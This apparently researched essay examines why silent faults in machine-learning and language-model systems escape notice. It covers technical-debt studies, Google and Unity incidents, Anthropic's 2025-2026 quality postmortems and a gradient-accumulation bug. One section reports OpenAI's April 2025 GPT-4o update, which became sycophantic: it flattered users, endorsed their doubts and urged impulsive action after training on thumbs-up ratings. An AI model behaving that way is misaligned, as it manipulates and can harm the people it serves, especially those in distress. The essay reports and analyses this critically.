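Many teams now build software around a language model that another company trains and runs. They write prompts, which are instructions to the model in ordinary language, and code that handles the answers. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared 159 projects of this type, all from after November 2022, with 159 older machine-learning projects and 159 other projects. Developers admitted technical debt in 3.95% of comments in the language-model projects, 4.10% in the older machine-learning projects and 3.23% in the other projects.

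The gap between machine learning and other software is much smaller here than in Bhatia and colleagues' study, which may mean that engineering practice has improved. But the rate for machine learning is more than double the earlier 1.87%, even though the researchers drew the machine-learning projects from the earlier study's collection and used the same detection software. Such large differences suggest that the rates depend heavily on when and how researchers count.

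The detection software also flags many comments wrongly. When the researchers checked 377 of the flagged comments from language-model projects, 44% weren't admissions of debt. If that holds for the rest, the true rate is about 2.2%. They didn't repeat the check for the other two groups, so we can't conclude much from the small difference between 3.95% and 4.10%.

Removing vague comments left 143 to classify. Of these, 32 (about 22%) belonged to three new types. The largest type describes temporary code that programmers mean to remove once an outside package changes. Another describes workarounds for missing features, such as "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3." A tokenizer splits text into the pieces that a model reads. A program that counts those pieces with a substitute could cut off a long document in the wrong place without reporting an error.

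Selvanayagam and colleagues also report that in language-model projects, programmers had removed the first admitted debt in only 4.2% of affected files, compared with 49% of admitted debts overall. Some of their timings look unreliable. They give a median of 1,144 days before the first admitted debt appears in a file, which is longer than the period from November 2022 to the end of their data collection in early November 2025.

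Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, started from 93,142 Python files that use language models, collected in January 2024, and found 6,042 comments admitting debt. They classified 998 of them:

| Type of debt | Comments | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 66 | 6.6% |
| Model settings, such as randomness or length of output | 45 | 4.5% |
| Frameworks that connect programs to models | 43 | 4.3% |
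| Cost of using the model | 21 | 2.1% |
| Training or examples given to the model | 6 | 0.6% |

Prompts were therefore the largest source of debt specific to language models, but more than 80% of the sample was debt of other kinds. The study also found that files using only OpenAI's models contained 54% of the admitted debt, but they contained 58% of all the comments too, so this doesn't suggest a particular problem with OpenAI. One comment in the sample shows how debt can make a later fault silent. A programmer had switched off a check after the LlamaIndex framework withdrew the feature that the check depended on.

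*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) divides the debts of AI systems into seven groups by root cause. One group covers data and software libraries, where debt often builds up as datasets change without anyone recording versions or monitoring them. Sculley and colleagues described a similar problem a decade earlier.

*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) argues that most prompt debt is silent and first shows up in live use instead of in comments. Its examples include phrases whose purpose nobody remembers, prompts that work only with one version of a model, and test results that only a former employee knew. A prompt doesn't record why someone added "do not apologize", or what would go wrong without it, even though its plain English makes it look self-explanatory. The claim is plausible, but the only count the paper offers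 in this discussion is Aljohani and Do's, which covers admitted debt. To measure silent debt, researchers could delete unexplained phrases one at a time from working prompts, or move the prompts to a newer model, and count how many answers get worse.

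## Why do such bugs survive in large technology companies?

Lundberg and colleagues claimed in *Explainable AI for Trees* that even the leading technology companies overlook many faults in their most important machine-learning software. This is surprising because large technology companies have experienced engineers and enormous amounts of data, which should make them good at finding silent faults. The paper cites only Zinkevich's guide to engineering practice at Google to support the claim.

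Zinkevich illustrates some of his 43 rules with anecdotes from Google products, but he doesn't count bugs or estimate how many go unnoticed. The guide is therefore good evidence that silent faults have lasted a long time in important software, but weak evidence that there are many of them.

### Google Play and YouTube

Zinkevich describes a table supplying data to the Google Play app store that went six months without an update. Refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. He adds that teams sometimes find tables that are months out of date, and that simply refreshing them can improve performance more than any other launch that quarter.

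Gradual damage probably explains the delay better than random noise does. If 5% of people who viewed an app installed it, and the stale table lowered that to 4.9%, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 745,000 views per window for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A large app store would collect that many very quickly. But a table goes out of date gradually. If the damage built up evenly over 180 days, each day's change was 1/180 of the total, and detecting it would take about 24 billion views per window. Comparing the install rate with that of six months earlier would capture the whole drop, but also the effects of new apps, holidays and every other launch in between. The refresh updated the whole table at once, so its effect was much easier to measure.

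Engineers working on YouTube's home page began saving the feature values that the live system used and training on those. Zinkevich reports "significant quality improvements" and simpler code, but gives no figure and doesn't identify a particular bug. The improvements suggest that the old training features had differed from the live ones.

Another fault came from copying code. The pipeline for What's Hot, a Google Plus page of popular posts, dropped older posts because the page was meant to show fresh ones. Engineers copied it for the Google Plus Stream, where older posts still mattered. Every step still worked as its first programmer had intended, so the copy dropped older posts too.

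### Unity's advertising losses

Unity makes software for building video games and also runs an advertising business. Its Audience Pinpointer tool estimates how valuable a user would be to an advertiser when an ad request comes in. According to Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022), a fault in the platform made Pinpointer less accurate early that year, and Unity also lost the value of some of its training data, partly because it had taken in bad data from a large customer.

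Unity estimated the cost at about $110 million for 2022. That total includes both problems and the new features delayed by repairs, so the bad data alone cost less, but Unity didn't break the figure down by cause. It expected about $66 million of the cost in the second quarter, $33 million in the third and $11 million in the fourth. Recovery was slow because correcting the input doesn't correct a model already trained on bad data. Unity had to rebuild the data, retrain and improve the model, and then wait for customers to increase their spending.

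Unity's total revenue did not show the problem at first. The first-quarter press release, *Company delivered record quarter with $320 million in revenue* (2022), reported growth of 36%. The division that included advertising had slowed sharply in February and March, but the division that sells design software grew by 65%. Unity (2022) reported total growth of only 9% for the second quarter.

This case shows how much a data fault can cost, but not how long one can survive, because Unity didn't explain in its remarks to investors when the faults began or how anyone found them. Shareholders sued in July 2022, but the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse lists the case as dismissed in April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Unity Software Investors Drop Insider Suit Against Directors* (2025) reports the end of a related suit, which accused board members of hiding data and code problems. The allegations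 therefore remain unproven.

### Ninety-six outages in one pipeline

In *How ML Breaks*, Google engineers Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience to examine outages in one of the company's largest and oldest continuous machine-learning pipelines. They classified each outage by whether its cause was specific to machine learning and whether it came from spreading the work across many computers. Most of the causes were not specific to machine learning.

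Huyen (2022), in *data distribution shifts and monitoring*, a set of notes for a Stanford course, reports that 60 of 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning. That leaves 36, or 37.5%, with directly related causes. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk by another Google engineer, describes 30% of the outages as "inherent to ML" and 40% as inherent to distributed systems. The 30% is lower than Huyen's 37.5%, perhaps because some causes involved machine learning without being inherent to it.

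The categories in these results describe the causes of failures, not their symptoms, so they don't show how many failures were silent. One of Huyen's examples of a cause outside machine learning is joining data from several sources incorrectly, which can happen in any data system. If this led to a missing payment in a payroll system, someone would probably complain, but in a machine-learning system it may only produce a slightly worse prediction that looks like any other. The review therefore suggests that good ordinary engineering would prevent many failures, including some silent ones.

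### Why a record of outages undercounts silent faults

Engineers write postmortems, which are reports on incidents, only about outages that somebody has noticed. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* summarises thousands of them from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of the outages and configuration changes another 31%. Both happen at a definite moment, so engineers can look for trouble just afterwards and undo the change to see if it stops. They can't do this when a table goes out of date slowly, because there is no definite moment to check.

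*Chapter 1. Introduction*, from an O'Reilly book on reliable machine learning that Underwood also worked on, warns that models can fail silently for reasons that don't arise in ordinary data pipelines, such as a change in the distribution of the data. If engineers notice a smaller fraction of these failures than of ordinary ones, the record will understate their share. Suppose they notice 90% of ordinary failures but only 30% of those specific to machine learning. The 60 recorded ordinary failures would then represent about 67 real ones, and the 36 others would represent 120. Machine learning would account for 64% of all failures instead of 37.5%. These detection rates are only illustrative, and the real ones can't be calculated from a list of known outages. *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures* (Vardhan, 2026) draws a similar conclusion about the whole industry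 from analyses of past incidents, so it has the same problem.

Counting outages also gives a one-day failure the same weight as a six-month one. Suppose a pipeline has 50 obvious failures a year, each lasting a day, and one silent fault that lasts half the year. If someone eventually finds the silent fault, it makes up 2% of the recorded failures. But on a randomly chosen day, there is a 50% chance that the silent fault is active and only about a 14% chance that any of the obvious failures is.

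A company can estimate how many faults it is missing by inserting some deliberately, as Lundberg and colleagues did when they swapped the operating rooms. If a team inserts 20 faults and its monitoring catches 8, the detection rate is about 40%. If the same monitoring caught 12 real faults in that period, there were probably about 30 in all. The company can also have two teams search independently. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The first team found a third of the second team's faults, so its 20 are probably about a third of the total, which would be 60. Together the teams have found 30, so about 30 are still missing.

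Both estimates are probably too low, because they assume that hidden faults are as easy to find as known ones. If one team misses a fault because it barely affects the loss, the other team will probably miss it too.

### What engineers describe in interviews

In interviews, engineers may mention problems that they never wrote up as outages. *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, by Shankar and colleagues, draws on interviews in 2021 and 2022 with 18 people who build or run live models. Six of them worked at companies with at least 1,000 employees, on advertising, cloud computing, recommendations and self-driving cars.

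Those six told several of the most relevant stories. An engineer who worked on recommendations described a feature in which half the values had been missing for "a long time". An engineer in cloud computing found that the value their software substituted for missing data had become corrupted. A manager in self-driving cars recalled a large code change in which someone had reversed the correct labels. A colleague caught this in code review, but the manager thought it would otherwise have been almost impossible to discover, because it would have reduced accuracy only slightly. Three other interviewees mentioned accidentally reversed labels. Yet a manager in advertising, also at a large company, considered code review "not worth the effort".

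Many of the engineers received more alerts than they could use. The recommendations engineer ignored most of them and estimated that 90% needed no immediate action. In years of work, only one had been serious enough to get up for in the middle of the night. Another advertising manager said that new colleagues "freak out" during their first turn on alert duty, so each starts by shadowing someone else. The manager's company had built a tool to identify the alerts worth reading. It could show, for instance, that an alert had appeared 1,000 times and that people had ignored it 45% of the time.

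Simple checks can produce this many alerts. If a team monitors 200 features and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, the team has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day and gets about 60 a month. If one real fault a month also raises an alert, only one alert in 61 is real. An engineer who ignores every alert will be right about nearly all of them but will miss every fault.

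Shankar and colleagues found their interviewees through professional networks and online groups, so their study can't show how common these problems are. But later work is consistent with their findings. In the 2024 version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, they report that they had expected maintaining live models to be largely automated but found that it took a great deal of manual work. In the 2025 focus groups described earlier, most groups still found it hard to tell a technical failure from a harmless change.

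### How retraining makes the damage look normal

As with the swapped room labels, retraining can hide a fault because the model adapts to it, but with some faults the loss recovers only partly. For example, a simple model that adds up the effects of several independent features might have a mean squared error of 40, or 50 without one of those features. If a fault gives each case another case's value for that feature, the error rises to 60, because the model loses useful information and also uses wrong values. Once the model retrains on the scrambled data, it learns to ignore the feature, and the error falls to 50.

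On a chart, this looks like a brief problem that went away. The team may never learn that the error is still 10 points higher than it should be, and the more often the team retrains the model, the shorter the visible spike will be. One interviewee's company retrained its model every day so that poor performance wouldn't last. Frequent retraining works well against drift, which is why several of the engineers weren't worried about slow changes in the world. But it also adapts the model to a broken feature, as if the fault were ordinary drift.

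The baseline can also shift. Underwood (2021) suggests in *SRE for ML* that automation might predict the reliability of a regularly retrained model from the average of its previous runs. If a team judged loss the same way, using the last 30 daily runs, the lasting 10-point increase in the example above would appear to shrink by a third of a point each day as more damaged runs entered the average. After 30 days, it would no longer be visible.

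A fixed target avoids this problem, and four of the interviewees described such minimum standards. But a 95% accuracy target won't reveal a fault that lowers accuracy from 98% to 96%.

### Whose job is it to notice?

Google's shared machine-learning platform grew to serve dozens of teams with hundreds of models, according to Underwood. McGlohon points out that pipelines may depend on one another and share feature data. A team that changes a shared feature will probably check that its own product still works, but the harm may appear only in another team's predictions, as in the delivery example. McGlohon recommends making sure that data owners know where and when others need their data, and that everyone knows whom to contact when something goes wrong.

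Some features have no owner. Zinkevich advises large teams to record who maintains each group of features, and to make sure someone else understands them before that person leaves. According to the interviews, engineers had set limits on acceptable data values by hand, but the limits became hard to maintain as the people who understood them left.

Even when a model is clearly getting worse, it may be unclear who should investigate. The developers know what the model is supposed to do, but once it is stable, the cause is often a stalled pipeline or a wrong setting, which the engineers who run the systems are better able to fix. After more than a decade of leading such engineers at Google, Underwood called the question of who should handle these problems "unsolved".

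Underwood (2021), in *Nothing to Recommend It*, illustrates the difficulty with an invented yarn shop. An engineer starts to investigate only after customers have complained about odd search results for several days and the finance department has noticed a fall in revenue. The engineer has to talk to customer support, finance, model developers, reliability engineers and retail managers. The model turns out not to be at fault, because the cause is warm weather and a supplier that has run out of light yarn. Underwood concludes that model quality is so hard to monitor that the public is often the first to notice a problem.

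### Launches, repairs and scale

Searching for silent faults also takes time away from building new products. Zinkevich writes that many teams have launched at least one model a quarter for years. A launch gives a team a result to report, while a search through old tables may find nothing. None of the engineers quoted here measured how companies reward the two kinds of work, but several of their accounts suggest that new work comes first. Unity's chief executive, John Riccitiello, told investors that the company had "built more for growth and less for resiliency". The company was adding monitoring, alerts and recovery systems after the losses had begun.

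Teams also have to choose which known bugs to fix. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, more than half of the interviewees described a shared list of bugs, which was often too long to deal with promptly. One engineer investigated in detail only when systematic mistakes affected many customers. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but a fault that affects one customer in 200 will usually be near the bottom of the list.

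At a large company, a fault that affects a small share of users can still affect a lot of people. Unity reported reaching more than 3 billion users a month, so a fault affecting 0.1% of them would affect more than 3 million. The extra data doesn't make such a fault correspondingly easier to see, because more traffic doesn't remove the day-to-day changes in loss described earlier.

### Are large companies worse than small ones?

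Large technology companies may well be better at catching such bugs than small ones, because they have safeguards that a company with two engineers may lack. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) describes TFX, Google's system for building pipelines, which checks both data and models. According to ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper*, Google also saves samples of live data and automatically compares them with the training data to detect skew. Large companies often release a new model to about 1% of their traffic first, so a bad one harms fewer people.

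Much of the evidence comes from Google because its engineers looked for faults and published what they found. A smaller app store with the same stale table might never have refreshed it, and nobody would have known about the lost installs. If one company reports 50 silent faults a year and another reports five, the first may have worse software or may be searching harder. Nobody has a reliable count of the faults either company missed.

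The Google Play and YouTube cases are also about a decade old. When Zinkevich wrote about them, many Google teams were already changing their systems to save live features, which should have reduced differences between training and live data. But these changes might not have caught the stale table at Google Play, since training and live use may both have read it.

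## Do the same faults escape notice in large language models?

Some of the same faults do escape notice in large language models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has published detailed accounts of faults that made a minority of answers worse for weeks before its engineers found the causes. OpenAI has described an update to ChatGPT that made answers worse for everyone while the company's main measures looked good. These accounts include more dates and mechanisms than the anecdotes from Google, though each comes from the company that made the mistake.

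### What companies measure instead of loss

During training, a language model's loss depends on the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next in existing text. If that probability was *q*, the loss is −ln *q*, which is about 0.1 when *q* is 90% and 2.3 when *q* is 10%. In live use, the model writes new text, so a team can't compute this loss because there is no real next token to compare with the prediction.

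Companies therefore rely on other averages. An evaluation gives the model a fixed set of tasks, such as programming problems that software can check, and the score is the share the model gets right. User ratings, such as thumbs up or thumbs down, are averaged into an approval rate. A/B tests compare such averages between users of the old and new versions. OpenAI lists all of these among its checks on ChatGPT updates in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

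A fault that affects few requests is diluted in these averages just as it is in the average loss. Suppose users approve of 90% of the answers they rate, and a fault affecting 0.8% of requests cuts approval of the affected answers to 45%. Overall approval falls by 0.36 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, a team would need about 109,000 ratings from before the fault and the same number from after it. If users rate one answer in a hundred, that means 10.9 million answers in each period. A very large service could collect that many in a day, but ordinary changes in who uses it could easily move approval by more than 0.36 points.

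An evaluation avoids that kind of noise because its tasks stay the same. But it covers only those tasks, and its requests may take a different path through the company's software than customers' requests.

### Three bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each needs its own adjustments to the software. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three bugs in this software that overlapped in late summer 2025.

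One was a routing error that sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version of the model, which could take in a million tokens at once. From 5 August, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share rose after Anthropic made a routine change on 29 August to how it spread requests among servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, as InfoQ (2025) also reports.

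The routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages usually went there too. The overall share of misrouted requests is therefore a poor guide to how any one person fared. Suppose 1,000 people send 50 messages each, and 0.8% of the 50,000 messages, or 400, go to the wrong server. If the errors fall at random, about a third of the people get at least one, and most of those get only one. If everyone affected instead has all 50 messages misrouted, the same 400 errors fall on just eight people.

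About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. The error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004%, or four in a million, on Google's. The same bug could therefore cause serious trouble for one group of customers while almost never affecting another.

The second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some of the servers that use Google's TPU chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. McAllister doesn't say what share of requests was affected.

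The last bug was in the step that picks each token. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. The software keeps the most probable ones, typically until their probabilities add up to 99% or 99.9%, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its probability. To save time, Anthropic's code found these tokens with an approximate search. The search was supposed to make mistakes only near the bottom of the list, but it sometimes dropped the most probable token.

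Suppose a model completing "The capital of France is" gives a 95% probability to "Paris", 3% to "located" and 2% to everything else. If the search drops "Paris", the software chooses among the remaining 5%, and "located" has a 60% chance. The sentence still continues fluently, so a reader might not suspect a fault.

This bug's history closely resembles the hidden debts that Sculley and colleagues described. Models computed the probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Different operations could then give different results for which token was most probable. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a problem that dropped tokens at a temperature of zero. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying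 cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the approximate search, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model settings.

The symptoms changed with unrelated details, such as which operations ran just before and whether the engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic restored the earlier version for its small Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September. On 12 September, it reported in *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its public status page, that one of the issues had also affected Opus 3. It later switched to an exact search and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

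### Why the evaluations missed them

McAllister reports that Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measures didn't capture the decline users described. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a stray character breaks a program, for example, Claude may read the error message, correct the line and finish the task. An evaluation that scores only the finished program counts this as a success, though a user would have waited longer and might have paid for the extra tokens.

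The evaluations were also not sensitive enough. McAllister doesn't say how much worse the misrouted answers were, but as a plausible example, suppose a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the score on an evaluation would fall by 0.16 points. If the evaluation has 1,000 tasks with independent results and a normal score of 80%, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A test at the 5% significance level would then raise an alarm almost exactly 5% of the time, the same as with no fault. In the worst hour, the score would fall by 3.2 points, and the chance of an alarm would still be only about 43%.

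Even this assumes that the evaluation's requests were routed the same way as everyone else's. Anthropic said it would start running evaluations continuously on its true production systems to catch errors like this one, which suggests that many of its earlier evaluations bypassed the faulty step. If they did, none of their requests could have been misrouted, and adding more tasks would not have exposed the error.

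Users detected the faults sooner than the evaluations did, but their reports were hard to interpret. Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints seemed contradictory. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the load-balancing change it had made that day. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those users hadn't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers.

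The routing error is strong evidence that a fault can harm a small share of cases and leave the usual averages looking normal. It lasted 24 days at a low rate before a change made it much worse. The corrupted output is weaker evidence, partly because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many requests it affected. Anthropic found it in about a week and afterwards added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Anthropic hasn't published its evaluation scores from those weeks, so outsiders can't tell whether they stayed flat or fell by an amount that looked like noise.

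### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

About six months later, users again complained that Claude had got worse, this time in Claude Code and two related products. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
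| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Claude usually gives better answers when it reasons for longer, but users wait longer and reach their usage limits sooner. Some had complained that Claude Code thought for so long that it seemed to have frozen. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning setting from high to medium after its tests showed that medium was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Users soon said that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and after a month the company reversed the change.

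This was a product decision, and Anthropic called it the wrong trade-off. Its internal tests had detected the decline, but the company underestimated how much users would mind. The episode therefore doesn't show that averages hide faults. A slight average decline may have concealed a large one on difficult tasks, but Anthropic hasn't published results that would settle this.

The deletion of earlier reasoning was a bug. When Claude works on a program, its past reasoning normally stays in the conversation so it can see why it made each edit. Servers also cache a temporary copy of the processed conversation to make the next request cheaper, but the copy expires if the user leaves. Anthropic decided that Claude Code would delete the old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, since the server would have to reprocess the whole conversation anyway.

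Instead, after one such break, the software deleted the earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning from its current piece of work. It kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users reported that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Automated evaluations would also tend to miss a bug like this because they usually run each task without an hour's break in the middle.

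The bug had a second symptom that might have been easier to measure. Each deletion changed the start of the conversation, so it no longer matched the server's temporary copy, and the server had to process more text from scratch. The share of requests that reused a stored copy should therefore have fallen in the affected sessions, even where Claude's answers were still acceptable. Anthropic believes this reprocessing explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly.

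Anthropic later gave the faulty code changes to its own models to review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 didn't. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which changes were faulty. In ordinary use, a reviewer would have to find the bug among many harmless changes without raising too many false alarms.

Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions included a break of more than an hour. Still, this is the clearest match in the 2026 account to a fault that badly affects one slice and does not affect the rest.

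### One line in a prompt

The last change was an instruction in the system prompt, the text a company places before each user's conversation. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool uses and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the change internally for several weeks and found no decline on the evaluations it ran.

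After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the brevity instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after release.

A drop of this size is surprisingly hard to measure. If it means three percentage points on an evaluation where the model normally scores 70%, the usual sample-size formula gives about 3,700 tasks for each version of the prompt, assuming the two sets of results are independent. But the team can give both versions the same tasks and look only at the ones where the results differ. Let *a* be the share of tasks that go from right to wrong, and *b* the share that go from wrong to right. The number of tasks needed for 80% power is then approximately

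$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,[\,a+b-(a-b)^2\,]}{(a-b)^2}$$

If 6% of tasks go from right to wrong and 3% go from wrong to right, a paired test at the 5% significance level needs about 780 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the net drop in accuracy, and many evaluations have fewer.

Running more evaluations also produces more false alarms, just as testing a loss chart every day does. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how many tasks each contained. The same drop appeared with two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though the models are closely related and presumably faced the same tasks.

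The instruction worked as written, so this was closer to a bad product decision than to a bug. It shows a different weakness of averages than the routing error did. The company's original set of evaluations didn't include the one that revealed the harm, and even if it had, averaging all the scores together could have hidden the problem.

Anthropic's explanation of why the problem took so long to understand resembles the argument in *Explainable AI for Trees*. The changes affected different parts of the traffic at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Engineers began investigating in early March, but at first they struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. Anthropic had already dealt with the other two changes by the time the brevity instruction appeared,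 so a user who complained throughout March and April could have been describing three different problems.

The changes were all in the products built around Claude and did not affect customers who called the model directly through Anthropic's API. An evaluation run through the API would therefore have found nothing wrong. Anthropic has said that more of its staff will now use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it will run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt.

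### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by having the model write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to produce more of the answers that score well. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its longer account, OpenAI said this signal can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main signal that was limiting flattery.

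Before the release, the evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour, and users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although people at the company had discussed the risk for some time.

The warning came from employees who talk to each new model and judge its responses, a practice OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the positive test results, and it released the update. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

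The testers' doubts are easier to recognize as a warning in hindsight, because they hadn't named sycophancy as the problem and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If they doubt half of all updates, blocking every release they doubt would delay many good ones. OpenAI still concluded that it should have paid more attention to the testers, and it promised to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the A/B test looks good.

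This incident gives little support to the claim that averages dilute rare faults, because the change affected answers throughout ChatGPT. The problem was that people often like flattery, so approval can rise as the answers get worse. The A/B test was also a poor independent check because it measured the same kind of feedback that the update had trained the model to get. As with the search engine that gained queries by getting worse, more data would not have helped.

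Dilution may have made things worse. Suppose 2% of conversations involve someone in distress, and flattery lowers approval among them from 90% to 60% while raising everyone else's from 90% to 91%. Overall approval still rises by about 0.4 percentage points. These figures are hypothetical, and some people in distress may have liked the answers that harmed them. But OpenAI said that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail, and that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

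The problem became apparent quickly in live use. OpenAI monitored feedback and its own signals for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version of the model on Monday.

### Visible errors and silent ones

Ordinary failures of the same services get attention much faster. On 16 June 2026, requests to Claude's Sonnet and Opus models began to fail, and the error rate reached about 10%. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), the failures began at 17:23 UTC, and the company posted a public notice at 17:29. A failed request returns an error, so software can count failures without knowing what a good answer would have been.

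The table compares how long the problems lasted. It leaves out the lower reasoning setting, which Anthropic chose knowingly, and the token-picking bug, which started and ended at different times in different models.

| Problem | Requests affected | Time until the company fixed it or began to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed requests, June 2026 | Up to about 10% | 2 hours |
| Brevity instruction | Claude Code and related products | 4 days |
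| Flattering update | ChatGPT generally | 4 days |
| Corrupted output | Not published | 8 days |
| Deleted reasoning | Sessions with a break of over an hour | 15 days |
| Routing error | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | 30 days |

The silent faults that affected only some requests lasted longest, as we would expect if averages hide such faults. But there are only six cases, and they differed in other ways too. Anthropic was already investigating complaints when it released the brevity instruction, which must have helped it find that problem sooner. Flattery is also easy for anyone to recognise, unlike a slightly worse answer to a programming question.

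Public status pages don't always make clear whether a model's answers have got worse or its requests are slow or failing. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice from 27 October, initially gave no cause, and "degraded performance" there could refer only to slow or failed requests. OpenAI also warns on the page that a particular customer's experience may differ because it reports availability as an aggregate over all customer tiers, models and types of error. A customer who uses one feature of one model could therefore get many errors in a day while the published figure hardly changes.

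### Training errors behind a normal loss curve

Teams watch the loss closely during training. It normally falls quickly at first and then more slowly. A sudden jump usually prompts an investigation, but an error that makes the model learn slightly less well can leave the shape of the curve unchanged. To detect such an error from the curve, the team would need to know how low the loss should have gone, which nobody knows for a new model.

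A bug that came to wide attention in October 2024 was in how training software averaged the loss. The software computes the loss on a batch of examples, then changes the model slightly to reduce it. If the batch is too big for memory, the software can process it in pieces and combine the results before changing the model. This is called gradient accumulation, and it should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once, apart from rounding.

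For *G* pieces, where piece *j* has *n_j* tokens and a total loss of *S_j*, the correct average is on the left and the one that common libraries computed is on the right:

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{G} S_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{G} n_j} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\frac{S_j}{n_j}$$

The faulty formula averages the loss within each piece of text, then averages those results. Suppose one piece has 100 tokens with an average loss of 3, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 2. The correct average over all 1,000 tokens is 2.1, but the faulty formula gives 2.5 because it counts each token in the short piece nine times as heavily as each token in the long one. Training therefore gives too much weight to short texts. If all the pieces contain the same number of tokens, the two formulas agree, so the error may not affect training runs that cut text into equal lengths.

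Benjamin Marie, who writes about training language models, noticed that runs with and without gradient accumulation reached different losses when they should have matched. Unsloth, which makes training software, traced the difference to this formula. Hugging Face, whose Transformers library is widely used to train models, confirmed the problem in *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) and corrected its code. A single loss curve would have looked normal, and the bug became obvious only when someone compared the two.

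*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, a tool that looks for training errors without relying on the loss. It records what happens inside training runs that work correctly, infers rules from them, and checks those rules during new runs. One rule is that when several chips each hold a copy of the same part of a model, the copies must stay equal. The paper's main example comes from the training of BLOOM, a large open language model, where a software bug let such copies diverge while the loss looked normal.

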